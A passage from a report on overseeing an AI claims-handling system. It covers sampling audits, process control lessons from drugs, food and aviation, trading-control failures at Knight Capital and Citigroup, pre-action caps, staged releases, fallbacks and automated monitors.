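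The insurer also needs to draw the random part so that every claim has the same chance of selection. Reviewers who take the first 600 claims decided each morning will never see a fault that affects only the claims the AI decides overnight, and neither formula will show that they have missed it.

### What a larger sample does not cure

Some harm can't be detected in any single case. Suppose the AI settles each of 10,000 car claims a week for £100 less than a typical human assessor would offer. Each offer is within the range a competent assessor might choose, so a reviewer would be right to pass it. Together the offers cost customers £1 million a week, 25 times as much as all the wrongful refusals. Even reading every claim individually would not reveal this. The insurer would have to compare the AI's offers as a group with what its assessors used to pay for similar cars.

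A sampling audit can also miss differences between groups. If the AI refuses 12% of claims from customers who write in a second language and 10% of everyone else's, each refusal may look defensible. A random sample that included 300 of the second-language claims would contain about 36 refusals instead of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The insurer can instead count every claim to produce the breakdown by customer type that the Consumer Duty calls for. Among 20,000 second-language claims, it would find 2,400 refusals where it expected 2,000, which is far too large a gap to be chance. The insurer can use this count to decide where to send its reviewers, though it doesn't show that any particular refusal was wrong.

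Sampling also fails when nobody can be certain what the right decision was. Two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether an old back injury caused a new one. If two reviewers would disagree about one claim in 100, a week's sample would contain 30 disputed claims and, on average, 0.3 serious errors. Reading more claims would increase both numbers in the same proportion. Reviewers can also disagree about how much an error matters. Pieces said in its defence that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. That seems a fair point, but it also means that a company that writes its own definition of "severe" can lower its severe error rate without changing the software.

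The prescription researchers measured how well their reviewers agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers scored 0.86 for the first version of the system and 0.81 for the second. That is enough agreement to measure an error rate of 20%, but far too little to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, where a handful of doubtful judgements would outnumber the real errors.

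Finally, the system may change before the audit is finished. Reviews of one version are weak evidence about the next, because even a small change can make a large difference. Asgari and colleagues tested several ways of instructing a model on the same 25 consultations. Rewriting the instructions cut the number of major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, which sounds like an improvement, produced 25.

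This limits what the insurer can prove. If its supplier updates the model every 12 weeks, the team can complete at most 36,000 reviews of any one version. Even if those reviews find no serious errors, they can only support the claim that the error rate is at most 1 in 12,000, or about 17 serious errors a week. The 100-week audit needed to support an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would span eight updates. Customers also change, and a storm or a new type of policy can produce claims unlike any the reviewers have seen.

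### The surveyors' rule

The surveying profession has already made random sampling compulsory for AI. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates surveyors, who value property and inspect buildings. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. It covers AI outputs that materially affect the service a surveyor provides.

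A named and qualified surveyor must take responsibility for a written decision on whether an ordinary output of that kind is reliable, and the decision must set out any assumptions and concerns. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that nobody can sensibly do this for every output of a high-volume system. Firms must instead take "randomised dip samples" at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output, sampled or not. RICS confirms in its summary that this duty binds individual members as well as firms.

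The standard doesn't specify how many outputs to sample, how often to sample them, or what error rate should prompt a firm to act. It also doesn't specify what a firm must do about the unread outputs when it finds a bad one. A firm that read 20 outputs a quarter would arguably comply, but finding no errors in those 20 wouldn't rule out an error rate of nearly 14%.

There is still a good case for the rule. Because the sample has to be random, a firm can't comply by reading only the easy cases, and the results can be used in the kind of calculation set out above. Sampling is also mandatory. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary proceedings and expects courts to do the same, so a surveyor who never sampled would find it hard to argue that she had acted as a responsible member of her profession. A fixed number would be awkward for a profession that includes both sole practitioners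 and multinational firms. There is also no agreed interval to prescribe. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that NIST, the American standards agency, considers the right frequency of monitoring an open question.

A surveyor's dip sample is much more likely to include a common error than a rare one. If software misvalues one home in 20 badly enough to matter, a sample of 60 valuations has about a 95% chance of including such an error. If other software overlooks a dangerous crack in one building in 5,000, a sample of 60 buildings has about a 1% chance of including one of those buildings, but the standard treats both uses alike.

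Firms could deal with this themselves by recording what their samples can detect. The standard already requires them to have a written policy on how human judgement fits with the AI, and a risk register that records how likely each risk is. If the insurer recorded this, it would have to write that random checks across all claims need 14 weeks to give a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error, and that its AI will wrongly refuse about 280 people in that time.

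## When defects are too rare to sample: process control in drugs, food and aviation

Makers of injections, astronauts' food and aircraft software faced the insurer's problem decades ago. They needed evidence of a defect rate too low for any practical sample to measure. They turned to process control, which assures quality by validating and controlling the production process instead of inspecting the output. This works best where people understand how defects arise.

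### Sterile drugs

In the usual sterility test for a large batch of injections, testers put the contents of 20 containers in a medium where microbes can grow and wait 14 days. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the 20 have only an 18% chance of including a contaminated container. If one container in 1,000 is contaminated, the chance is 2%. A manufacturer would have to test 299 containers to have a 95% chance of catching 1% contamination, and the test uses up every container tested. According to PIC/S's *Annex 17, Parametric Release*, a text agreed among medicines inspectorates, the test can detect only a major failure.

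GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) traces the change of approach to the 1970s, when a series of contaminated bottles of injectable fluid led regulators and manufacturers to pay more attention to the manufacturing process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the principle, repeated in its *Guidance for Industry* on process validation, that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure quality. Validation means collecting evidence, from the design stage onwards, that a process consistently delivers a good product.

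To validate a steam steriliser, engineers first measure how quickly heat kills the hardiest spores. They then load the machine as they would in production, put temperature probes and live spores in the places that heat up most slowly, and run it several times. After that, staff record the conditions in every cycle. They validate the process again when the equipment, the load or the product changes, and the FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* had a section on timely revalidation. None of this guidance is binding, and a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the underlying regulations.

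The target for products sterilised in their final containers is a *sterility assurance level* of one in a million, meaning that at most one container in a million still holds a live microbe. Suppose each container starts with a million spores, and each minute at 121°C kills 90% of those left. After 6 minutes, an average of one spore per container survives. After 12 minutes, the average is one millionth of a spore, so about one container in a million is not sterile.

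Nobody has observed that rate. By the rule of three, an end test would need three million clean containers to support it. Engineers extrapolate the figure from kill rates measured when many more spores survive. The extrapolation is credible because heat kills spores in a regular way and real containers usually start with far fewer microbes than the calculation assumes.

A manufacturer that has validated its process can apply for parametric release, which the European Medicines Agency defines as releasing a batch on its process data, such as temperature, pressure and time, without a sterility test. The manufacturer must first convince the regulator that the chosen conditions sterilise the product, then show for each batch that the whole load reached them. Under the PIC/S text, the officials who assess the product and those who inspect the factory decide jointly whether to allow it. ECA Academy's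 *Revised Annex 17* (2018) describes how the European Union's rules extended this approach from sterility to other routine end tests. In its 2025 rules on veterinary medicines, the European Union reasoned that manufacturers should not be able to rely on the end test alone to show sterility.

Process control fails when nobody carries it out. In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped steroid injections contaminated with mould, and more than 60 people died. Prosecutors said staff had run the steriliser for too short a time and not verified that it worked. Because the company operated as a pharmacy rather than a drug manufacturer, it had never had to prove its process to the FDA.

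### Food

Food poisoning in a space capsule could have killed an astronaut. NASA Spinoff's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* says that for the early Gemini flights, NASA's team tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. Food Safety Magazine adds that manufacturers had to test so much food that little was left to eat.

For the Apollo missions, Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury, looked instead for the points in production where something could go wrong. According to NASA, they set up a control at each point, monitored it and documented the work. Their method became hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which has seven steps. The examples for the last five steps come from the American Institute in Taiwan's *HACCP*.

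1. Analyse the hazards, such as *Salmonella* in raw chicken.
2. Find the critical control points, where a control can prevent or remove the hazard. Cooking is one.
3. Set a critical limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature and time.
4. Decide who will monitor the limit, and how.
5. Decide what to do when a batch misses the limit, such as cooking it again or throwing it away.
6. Keep records.
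7. Verify that the system works, for example by testing the thermometers.

Pillsbury used the method for its own products, and American regulators later required it for seafood, juice, meat and poultry, according to Food Safety News. A meat company writes its own plan and can start production without getting it approved. Inspectors then check the plan, the records and the plant.

The results since then are mixed. The US Department of Agriculture phased in its rule for meat and poultry between 1998 and 2000. Its tests found *Salmonella* on about 20% of broiler chickens before the rule, 11.5% in 2002 and 16.3% in 2005. The initial fall is hard to credit to the plans alone, because the same rule introduced limits on *Salmonella* and government tests to enforce them. Reported *Salmonella* infections in people showed no lasting decline over the first decade, though chicken is only one source of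 them.

*HACCP Is Dead*, from the Institute of Food Technologists, contrasts the original method with the compulsory one. NASA excluded any food without an adequate control point, whereas regulators can require a plan from a chicken plant that has no step that reliably kills *Salmonella*. The plant can reduce the bacteria by washing and chilling its carcasses, but the kill step is cooking, which happens in the customer's kitchen.

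### Aviation software

Aircraft makers face the most demanding standard of the three industries. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects such a failure to be so unlikely that it will not happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* puts this probability at about one in a billion per flight hour, and adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

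Critical aircraft systems need failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour because fleets fly for so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

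Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

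Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem, because the common ones show up first and the rest take much longer to appear. Butler and Finelli took one experimental program and projected how its failure rate would fall as programmers removed its bugs. They would have to remove 23 to reach the required level, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

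The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. A manufacturer can instead use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The manufacturer has to do more of this work when a failure would have worse consequences. The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level it regulates. EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, translates the safety objective for development errors into a level of confidence in this process. The manufacturer therefore shows the regulator that it worked carefully, and the regulator infers that dangerous failures will be rare.

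Littlewood and Strigini objected that this inference is weak. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their reliability target. With no other knowledge, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, which here is 11/12, or about 92%. Passengers expect near-certainty, and few methods have a record of even ten successes out of ten. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still found little hard evidence on how much good practice improves the odds. In a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because no available method gave trustworthy results.

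Yet airliners rarely crash because of their software, so the process must be achieving something. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an explanation. Careful development gives some probability, f, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have one, let q be the chance that it causes a failure on any given flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then:

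f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^n

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If f is 99%, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of never suffering such a failure, however long it flies. Regulators also need confidence at first in only a few aircraft for perhaps six months, rather than in the whole fleet for its lifetime. If those aircraft fly safely, their record supports the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and his colleagues offered this as a theory to test with certifiers. The theory depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured well.

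*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates what happens if f is lower. Suppose 90% of newly certified aircraft types have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight, but 10% have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new type who knows only this faces a risk of about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. That risk falls only as the type flies safely under close monitoring.

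Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that the failure of a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. CBS News reports that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing never told the FAA, whose rules did not require it to. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the committee's chair complained that Boeing and the FAA had both found the certification "compliant". The weak point was Boeing's assumption about how well a person would catch the machine's mistake, and an insurer makes the same kind of assumption about its reviewers.

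A more recent case ended better. In November 2025 Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family (Airbus, 2025). Fifteen people had reportedly been hurt when one aircraft lost height, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). About 6,000 jets, more than half the fleet, needed a fix. Most only had to go back to an earlier certified version of the software, which took about two hours per aircraft, according to Reuters' *Airbus Issues Major A320 Recall, Threatening Global Flight Disruption* (2025). Certification had missed the fault, but Airbus knew which aircraft had it and had a safe version to return to.

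### Medical devices that change

Drugs and aircraft software change slowly enough for a regulator to review them again each time, but AI models change often. In the United States, a company generally needs the FDA's authorisation before it sells a medical device and again before it makes a significant change to it. That requirement would be awkward for a model that its developer retrains every few months.

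In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking approval again, as long as it follows the plan.

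Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours on adults' scans. Its plan could cover retraining the model on images from a new make of scanner, but not using the software on children, because the device has to stay within its intended use. An early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which shows staff how to hold an ultrasound probe to get a good picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the agency had formal guidance on such plans.

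A plan works only as well as its tests. If a retrained model has a new fault that affects one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 scans will miss it about nine times in ten. There is also little public evidence yet on how models have performed after being changed under these plans.

### What carries over to AI

The insurer can copy much of this. It can find the points where claims go wrong, set limits there, control changes to the system and validate it again after each one. But it mostly can't copy the known mechanism that makes a steriliser's settings such good evidence. Hotter steam and longer exposure kill more spores, so the manufacturer can add a few minutes as a safety margin. A claims model has no equivalent setting. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, which fails on particular, unobvious combinations of inputs rather than when some measurable stress becomes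 too great.

Process control is harder with neural networks. An aircraft engineer can trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which draws lessons from aerospace and medicine for auditing AI, notes that it is hard to interpret a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), let alone relate them to what the system is supposed to do.

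The theory that explains aviation's success doesn't apply to the insurer's AI either, because it relies on a good chance that the software has no dangerous faults, and the insurer already knows that its AI makes serious errors. With that chance (f) at zero and an error rate of one in 10,000 decisions, the probability of processing a week's 200,000 claims without a wrongful refusal is about two in a billion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) offers a more promising method for AI. It derives cautious limits on how often the software errs, but an assessor still needs evidence to put into the formulas.

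In theory, the insurer has one advantage over an aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet their standard. The insurer could similarly run its AI on a million old claims in a few days. But as they also pointed out, someone has to determine whether each answer is right. At six minutes a claim, that would take the insurer's ten reviewers more than six years.

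### A control plan for the insurer

The insurer can't explain why the model makes a particular mistake, but it can set conditions that the model's inputs and outputs must meet. Ordinary software can check most of these conditions on every claim.

| Control point | Critical limit | If a claim or change misses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents arrive | Every page is legible and in a language the insurer has tested | A person reads the original and decides |
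| The system retrieves the policy | The terms are those in force on the date of the loss | Software holds the claim until it has the right terms |
| The AI refuses a claim | The refusal cites a real policy term and a document in the file | A person decides the claim afresh |
| Someone changes the system | The new version passes a fixed set of tests | The old version stays in use |

The third limit is the weakest, because an AI can cite a real clause and a real invoice and still misinterpret them.

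The insurer should validate the plan before relying on it. It can test the first three controls on the 100 old wrongful refusals that it already used to test its reviewers. If the controls stop 75 of them, the true share of such errors they would stop is probably between 65% and 83%, although the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody once noticed. At 75%, the controls would stop 15 of the 20 weekly errors before a refusal letter went out.

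Suppose also that the controls hold 2,000 claims a week for a person to check, which takes 200 of the reviewers' 300 hours. If the reviewers catch 60% of the 15 wrongful refusals among them, as they did with the planted errors, they prevent nine a week. Eleven remain, five that passed every limit and six that the reviewers missed, so the weekly cost to customers falls from £40,000 to £22,000. This is a large improvement for a team that used to find one serious error every three weeks, but the process is still far less reliable than a steriliser.

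The other 1,000 reviews should stay random, because the controls deal only with hazards that the insurer has thought of. Finding no errors in a week's sample would rule out only a rate above 600 errors a week, so the sample is mainly useful for noticing when something has gone badly wrong. Staff also need to test the controls, just as a cook tests a thermometer. They could submit a deliberately blurred invoice every day and check that the system holds it.

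Each model update needs a new validation. Suppose the insurer runs the old and new versions on one week's 200,000 claims, without letting the new one send any letters, and the two disagree on one claim in 200. Reviewers can read all 1,000 disagreements in 100 hours and see which version was right more often. They would miss errors that both versions make, but would have a good chance of catching a new fault before it reached a customer. The insurer could then copy the aircraft regulators and let the new version decide a small share of claims before it decides them all.

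The insurer can also write its own change control plan. It might let the supplier improve how the model reads invoices, as long as the tests pass, but require senior staff to decide again before the AI handles a new type of policy or refuses claims above £50,000. If the supplier replaces the model without telling the insurer, the validation no longer applies to the system in use. The contract needs to give the insurer notice of every change, time to test it, and the right to keep the old version running until testing is finished.

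## When errors spread faster than corrections: limits set before the system acts

Testing updates before they go live makes a bad release less likely, but some will still get through. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Senior staff could see that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but they had no quick way to stop it.

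### Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

A Knight program called SMARS took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and it didn't retest Power Peg.

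A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the new programme reached the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

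Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have taken effect almost at once. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg there too.

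| What went wrong | Control that Knight lacked |
|---|---|
| A technician missed a server | A second person to check each installation |
| Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete | A new test whenever someone changes old code |
| Nobody acted on 97 emails | Error messages that feed into monitoring |
| SMARS sent out far more orders than it should have | A comparison of orders going out with orders coming in |
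| The position passed its limit | A firm-wide limit that blocks further orders |
| Staff removed the wrong code | Written guidance on when to disconnect a system |

The controls in the first three rows would have caught this mistake. Comparing orders and enforcing a firm-wide limit would have contained many other mistakes, including ones nobody had thought of. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

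Knight had installed the new code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July. But the exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so in the early stages the code apparently handled none of the orders it was meant for. A staged release helps only if the new version does real work at each stage and someone looks at the results.

### The trading rules

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule that the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to block three kinds of order before they reach the market: those that would exceed a pre-set limit on credit or capital, those with an excessive price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, but it must generally keep the controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", review them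 at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but they hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective because he had to certify that the controls themselves complied. He hadn't noticed the wording and believed he had done so. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). An insurer's board could make the same mistake if it asked whether each safeguard worked but not what would happen if the claims AI went wrong.

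The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to:

- test algorithms away from live trading, and have a person chosen by senior management authorise each release
- set limits beforehand on the number, price and value of orders, and on how many markets and financial instruments the algorithm trades
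- automatically block orders with an excessive price, value or size
- disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on
- generate alerts within five seconds of a suspicious event
- be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality"
- check every year that the systems can cope with twice the heaviest traffic of the past six months, and test the plans for shutting them down

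The limit on repeated executions would probably have helped Knight most, because it works even if nobody notices the problem. With a kill function, someone still has to decide to use it, and it can't undo trades already made. It should at least be quick: the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market supervisors, expects a single decision to be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any group of them.

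Supervisors have begun to apply these rules to AI. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, suggests that firms consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. When setting limits, firms should consider the risks from trading signals produced by newer AI, including generative AI. To prevent loops like Knight's, they should apply limits to a customer's whole order as well as to each piece of it. American bank regulators, by contrast, left AI agents out of their 2026 guidance on models.

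### Citigroup's 711 alerts

Ten years after Knight, Citigroup's London trading business had many of the right controls, but they stopped only part of a much simpler mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The FCA says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks and large investment firms, puts the amount that reached the algorithm at $196 billion. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices briefly fell.

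According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling down to read them. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York did. Each stock had a hard limit of $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million.

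The monitoring teams didn't catch the mistake either. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was on leave, and the staff covering for it didn't react to 284 alerts about orders above the maximum size. The trader found the mistake about 15 minutes after entering the order. The algorithm probably limited the damage by spreading the sale over the rest of the day, and it had sold less than 1% of what it had received.

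The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. ESMA reports that a 2024 review across the EU found that most firms had such controls but applied them differently and not always robustly.

### How harm adds up

When a system makes errors at a steady rate, the number of people it harms is:

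error rate × decisions per hour × hours until someone stops it

The total harm is the result multiplied by the average harm per error. The hours include the time to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the system, and Knight lost time on all three.

Suppose a bad update from the insurer's supplier makes the AI refuse a valid claim in 1% of its decisions, a hundred times the usual rate. The reviewers should find one of these errors in their sample within hours. But if managers discuss the results only once a week, the AI will have wrongly refused 2,000 people by the time anyone acts, costing customers £4 million.

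| Share of claims the update decides | When the insurer stops it | Claims decided | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | After a week | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| All | After a day | 28,600 | 286 |
| All | After three hours | 3,570 | 36 |
| 5% | After a week | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5% | After a day | 1,430 | 14 |

The reviewers need about three hours, on average, to find two errors, assuming they are at work. Monday morning is a better time to install the update than Friday evening, because if the insurer installs it at nine on a Friday evening and nobody reads a claim until nine on Monday morning, the AI will wrongly refuse 714 people over the weekend.

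Stopping the AI faster does little about its usual 20 errors a week, because they are so rare that almost all the delay comes from noticing them.

### Staged release

Releasing the update to 5% of claims first would cut the number of people harmed from 2,000 to 100, even if managers still met once a week. But the reviewers would have to read more of the claims handled by the new version. If they kept choosing from all claims at random, only about 150 of their 3,000 weekly reviews would involve the new version, and they would have about a 35% chance of finding none of its errors. If they spent half their time on the new version, they would find about ten errors.

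Staging a good update makes most customers wait for it. If an update would halve the usual 20 errors, holding it at 5% for a week would lead to about ten more wrongful refusals than a full release. But if the update is as bad as the one in the example, staging protects 1,900 people. Staging is therefore worth doing if more than about one update in 200 is that bad.

The insurer has to choose the 5% at random, because trying the update only on car insurance would teach it nothing about foreign hospital invoices. Staging also does little to reveal rare faults, since a new fault affecting one decision in 10,000 would produce about one error in the first week.

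### Caps on value and rate

A pre-action limit is a cap, block or required approval that software enforces before an action takes effect. Caps are the simplest but are hard to set well.

If the AI refuses one claim in ten, it normally refuses about 119 an hour. A cap of 170 refusals an hour would take about 17 minutes to stop a version that refused half of all claims. The bad update in the example would raise refusals only to about 131 an hour, so the hourly cap would hardly ever stop it. A daily cap of 3,050, compared with a normal 2,857, would usually stop the bad update, but only after about 23 hours. A storm that brought in 10% more claims could also trip the daily cap, unless the insurer limited the share of claims refused instead of the number.

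An AI agent that spends money needs a cap on its total spending as well as on each purchase. If the only limit is £500 per purchase, an agent stuck in a loop can spend £500,000 in a thousand purchases. The agent must also be unable to change the cap or avoid it by splitting one purchase into several. It is safest to enforce the cap in separate software that the organisation controls, much as the market access rule requires of brokers.

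### Delay before irreversible steps

The insurer could have its software hold every refusal letter for 24 hours. If the reviewers found the bad update within three hours, staff could withdraw all 36 wrongful refusals before any customer heard about them. When an agent deletes a file, the software could move it to a holding area for a month before erasing it.

Everyone who was correctly refused would find out a day later. A delay also achieves nothing unless a person or software checks the decisions during it. It would rarely help with the usual 20 errors, because the reviewers seldom find them. Some actions can't wait. A bank that suspects fraud has to stop a payment within seconds, so it should choose a stop that it can lift just as quickly.

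### Human approval for a few actions

The IMDA group suggested graduated oversight, in which people are more involved when an action carries more risk. To apply this, an organisation can rank its AI's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action at the insurer | Control |
|---|---|
| Pay an ordinary claim | The AI acts, and people check a sample |
| Refuse an ordinary claim | The letter waits a day, with an automatic cap on refusals |
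| Refuse a claim above £50,000 | A person decides first |
| Erase claim records | Software blocks it |

The top approval tier has to stay small. If the insurer required approval for all 20,000 refusals a week, its ten reviewers would have 54 seconds for each one, and many would start approving without reading. Citigroup's pop-up shows one way this approval fatigue can happen: the trader had the information but could dismiss hundreds of warnings at once. ESMA's briefing recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order details. The insurer could ask the approver to type in the amount and the reason for the refusal.

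Approvals also cause delay, especially when the approver is away. The action should then wait by default, but the organisation needs a trained deputy who can approve it, because people under pressure will otherwise look for a way round the rule.

### Automatic stops and a tested fallback

A cap, a run of errors found by reviewers, or an automated monitor can trigger an automatic stop, which will sometimes be unnecessary. If the insurer stops its AI for a day and has nothing to replace it, 28,600 people wait. If each day's wait costs a customer £5 on average, a needless stop would cost customers about £143,000, while a day of the bad update would cost them about £571,000. On those figures, the insurer should stop the AI whenever it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the update is bad.

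If the insurer has a fallback ready, it can reasonably stop the system much sooner. When the previous version can take over within minutes, hardly anyone has to wait, and a false alarm wastes little more than the time spent investigating it. The insurer must be able to make the switch itself. ESMA says that a trading firm's contracts should let it suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and an organisation that deploys AI should ask for the same right.

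Going back to the old version fixes the problem only if the update caused it. If a hospital changes the layout of its invoices, both versions may misread them. The insurer then needs a plan, made in advance, for working without the AI, because ten reviewers can decide only 3,000 of the week's 200,000 claims. It could let simple software pay small claims without further checks, accepting some overpayments, and give the reviewers the claims from customers who most need the money.

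Knight made matters worse when it tried to go back to its old code, so the insurer should rehearse its fallback. Staff could switch to the previous version on an ordinary working day and measure the time from the first alarm until the last letter is held back. If this takes them a day, the insurer should plan for 286 wrongful refusals, rather than 36, from a bad update released to everyone.

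## Checking every output with automated monitors

Caps and automatic stops do little about the insurer's usual 20 wrongful refusals a week. Finding them requires examining all 200,000 claims, which an automated monitor can do but ten people can't.

### How a monitor works

Banks already use monitors to look for money laundering. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), a criminal charge against an American bank, describes the usual arrangement. Software checks transactions against a set of rules, which banks call scenarios, and generates an alert when a transaction or series of transactions meets a scenario's conditions. Analysts review each alert and decide whether to investigate further or report it to the Treasury.

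The insurer's control plan already uses rules like these. They are inexpensive and easy to explain, but they find only faults that someone anticipated.

A statistical alarm detects departures from the normal pattern. If the AI usually refuses 10% of claims with foreign hospital invoices and one week refuses 20%, the alarm goes off even if each refusal looks reasonable. People still have to find out which of those refusals, if any, are wrong.

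An AI grader reads the file and the decision, then answers set questions, such as whether the cited clause excludes what happened. Many graders are language models that write a verdict and an explanation. A newer kind, the decision model, returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds are cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had both make about 5,000 judgements on essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. A decision model called Jev cost 6 cents in total, and the most expensive of three language models cost about $20. At those prices, asking one question about each of the insurer's claims would cost between $2.50 and $820 a week. The actual cost would be higher, because a claims file is usually longer than a chatbot reply.

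A grader's score becomes a flag only if it passes a threshold chosen by the insurer, who also has to decide what happens after a flag. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose an untested design in which software intercepts each output, classifies its risk, and then lets it through, alters it, blocks it or holds it for a person. The software records what it did in a log that would reveal any tampering.

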